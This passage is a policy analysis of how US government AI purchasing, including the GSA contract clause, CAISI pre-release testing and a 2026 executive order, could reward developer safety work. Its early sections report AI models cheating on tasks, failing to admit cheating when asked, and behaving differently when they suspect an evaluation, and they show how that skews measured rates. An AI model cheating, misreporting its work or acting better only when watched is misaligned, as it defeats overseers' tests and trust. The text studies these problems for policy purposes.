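| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These differences are large enough to support a minimum safety standard. A limit of 10%, for example, would exclude the last two models and admit the rest. Google has one model on each side of that limit, so a buyer would need to test the specific model it is buying rather than rely on the developer's record.

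Small differences are much less reliable. In a test of 125 runs (25 scenarios with five attempts each), a model whose true cheating rate is 2.4% has about a 20% chance of being caught once or not at all, and about an 18% chance of being caught five times or more. Two models with the same true rate could therefore score 0.8% and 4%.

Turning a cheating rate into a score for dividing orders is harder still. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic were the two developers sharing $160 million, with k at 4. If the score is the percentage of honest runs, which is 99.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 95.9 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI receives $85 million. If the score is one divided by the cheating rate, OpenAI receives nearly all of the $160 million. Both scores use the same test results, so developers would have a strong incentive to lobby over the formula.

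Other tests can produce a different ranking. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives results from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran each model 475 times on hacking tasks. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, compared with 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus. Gray Swan tested newer models on different tasks, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but a buyer could favour a different company depending on which test it used.

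Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

A more serious difficulty is that a model may notice it is being tested. In December 2026, the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good results harder to interpret, although it does not show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

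Suppose one model cheats 10% of the time in normal use and 1% of the time when it identifies a likely test. If it does so in 96% of test runs, its measured rate is (0.96 × 1%) + (0.04 × 10%) ≈ 1.4%. A second model cheats 4% of the time in all circumstances. A buyer comparing measured rates would choose the first model, although it cheats two and a half times as often in normal use.

Private test questions, which Gray Swan uses, stop a developer from training on the answers, but a model may still detect that it is being tested. A better check is to examine a random sample of the work an agent has done for its users. The government could do this with its own records, but it would need skilled staff to read them, and the check comes too late to prevent the first accident.

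### What the GSA's clause rewards

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, has written a contract clause that applies when agencies buy chatbots, agents and other products based on language models. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA published drafts in March and June 2026 and issued the final text at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add the clause to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large marketplace for commercial products, on 6 November, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

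The clause lets the government run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. It also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time. The provisions that Will and Wiley describe set no pass mark for safety and offer no extra payment for a good result. They give developers some reason to avoid a very bad result, but little reason to aim for an excellent one.

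The June draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the problem. The final wording drops that limit, so officials can act on a suspicion without first proving a fault. The change also makes safety work less valuable to a developer, because fixing the problem no longer guarantees that the suspension will end.

GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government keep its tests secret. Secret tests are harder to game, but the government could also have withheld the results, so a developer might have failed without learning what to fix. GSA partly corrected this in June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the new draft required the government to give a supplier written notice, enough information to understand the complaint and a chance to fix the problem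 before the supplier became liable for termination costs.

The final clause requires contractors to report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards or makes its answers less truthful. This discourages developers from quietly loosening safeguards to make a product faster or more compliant. However, the developer decides whether a change is material, and the clause doesn't cover dangerous flaws that were in the model from the start.

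The financial penalty is small. If the government ends a contract because the supplier broke its terms, the supplier may have to pay the agency's cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order, or $5 million on a $20 million order. Safety work that cut the chance of termination from 15% to 5% would then save the supplier at most $500,000 in expected payments. The payment also doesn't cover the harm an accident does to others.

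In the March draft, this liability applied only if a supplier broke the "unbiased AI principles", a set of rules on truthfulness and political neutrality that follow from a 2025 executive order. An unsafe but politically neutral system would not have triggered it. The Department of Energy has gone further by treating compliance with the same principles as "material" to a company's eligibility for award and payment, as Tillipman recounts. The government can therefore write strict minimum requirements into AI contracts, but it has done so for neutrality before doing so for accident safety.

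Two other parts of the March draft could have made accidents more likely. One barred a system from refusing a request because of its developer's own policies, and this might well have ruled out refusing to delete records that nobody can restore. The other gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", much like the Pentagon's "any lawful use". In June, GSA replaced that licence with one limited to the purposes in the contract.

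The March draft also banned developers from using government data, including feedback that contained it, to improve their models. The June version kept the ban on training. Like OpenAI's rule against training on data from ChatGPT Mil, this makes it harder for developers to learn from failures. The March draft let officials authorise other uses in writing, and officials could use a similar power to release incident records with the sensitive details removed.

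### Critics and defenders of the clause

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the drafts' unbiased AI principles and possible exclusion of open-source AI, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the entire rule.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports GSA's aims, criticized the March version in more detail in *GSA and the Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It warned that applying one demanding clause to every purchase would reduce the number of suppliers, slow updates and push developers to build separate versions for the government. It proposed a short set of rules that nobody could waive, on matters such as privacy and incident reporting, plus further requirements for each order based on its risk.

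There is a good safety argument, as well as a cost argument, for setting requirements in each order rather than across the whole contract. A chatbot that summarises documents does not need the same tests as an agent that can change medical records. If uniform requirements left fewer suppliers, the government would also find it harder to drop a careless one. And if a developer can meet the rules with a special government version, its other users get no benefit. But a hurried official may leave the requirements out of an order, as can happen with other transaction agreements.

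Most of the reaction to the final text was about politics and data, not accidents. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology calls the text a "significant improvement" on the drafts. GSA had removed most mentions of the unbiased AI principles and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to reject a company over content they dislike.

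The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, has a similar objection to any system of government approval. It argues that a later administration could turn a requirement to block help with cyberweapons into a requirement to explain why a model disagrees with federal policy. The GSA clause makes that easier by listing safety and ideological content in the same sentence. It also weakens the incentive to work on safety, because a developer can't tell whether safety or ideological content will decide its next suspension. A separate safety test with a published standard would avoid both problems.

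### Pre-release testing and the June 2026 order

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the Commerce Department's voluntary tests of unreleased models. It has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that adds a second process. Officials are to develop secret tests for identifying "covered frontier models", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers may offer the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement.

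Tillipman argues that government contracts could make the process compulsory anyway. An agency could give extra credit to bidders that have taken part, or exclude those that haven't. Few agencies can test an advanced model themselves, and no official wants to be responsible for buying one that causes a major cyber incident, so agencies will tend to rely on a central assessment. CAISI already has an agreement to help GSA evaluate models for USAi, a platform where agencies try out and adopt AI.

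The order is a poor basis for rewarding safety because its designation shows that a model has dangerous abilities, not that it behaves well. If an agency gives credit for taking part, it rewards a developer for submitting its model, whatever the test results. The designation could also help sales, since the order directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure obtain covered models where appropriate. That would give developers another reason to make their models more capable.

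A secret threshold also leaves developers without a clear standard to work towards and makes it harder for a company that loses a contract to challenge the decision. Tillipman accepts that the test questions have to stay confidential, because developers would otherwise train for them. But she wants the government to publish its general method, approve independent testers and give CAISI responsibility for a public standard, with secret details about threats in a separate annex. A week after the order, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order.

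The process soon looked less voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The framework was due by 1 August, but The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November.

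The government's power to delay a release gives developers a much stronger incentive than a Pentagon contract does. Anthropic's revenue is about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would add 5% to that, a month's delay would cost about $280 million, more than the maximum value of the company's 2025 Pentagon agreement. But developers can respond with safety work only if they know what the government will accept.

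### Making federal contracts depend on a safety review

Three weeks before the order, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed a true safety floor in a letter to Trump. To hold federal contracts, a developer would first have to complete a government evaluation and receive approval to release its model. CAISI would develop the tests, which would cover help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The tests might later cover AI that acts harmfully on its own or resists oversight. The order instead made participation voluntary.

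The proposal would reward developers for reducing the most dangerous kinds of misuse, but at first it would do little about ordinary accidents. For example, a model could pass every weapons test and still delete another team's files. The proposal would apply only to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computing for advanced models in the previous year, or earned at least $500 million a year from AI. That spares small firms the expense, but a smaller developer in a parallel award could skip a review that its rivals had to pass.

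The threat of losing federal contracts may also be too weak on its own. A developer that would lose $280 million in commercial sales while waiting for approval may prefer to give up a contract that brings in at most $100 million a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation seems to recognise this, since it also wants Congress to create an enforcement office that can impose fines.

Government purchasing can sometimes influence a whole market without fines. In Tillipman's example, federal agencies had to buy technology that people with disabilities could use. Many suppliers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain a separate government version, and other customers began to ask for the same evidence of accessibility. Safety work could spread in the same way if it improves the underlying model, but this is less likely if a developer can meet the contract's requirements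 by adding a filter to the government's copy.

Other parts of the letter address problems that a pass mark can't solve. Developers would report incidents and near misses even for unreleased models, because outsiders had already gained access to Anthropic's Mythos without permission. A public record of methods and results, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details, would let agencies compare developers that had all passed and give extra credit to the safest. Reviewers would have to step aside if their part of the government was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer. Under that rule, Pentagon staff could not have reviewed Anthropic's models during the 2026 dispute.

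In August the group followed the letter with a plan for binding national standards, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). A regulator would base the standards on best practice and could never lower them. This rule could encourage a leading developer to do more on safety, because a method it has already mastered might become a requirement that its rivals have to spend money to meet. It could also discourage a developer that expects each improvement it makes to become a permanent obligation.
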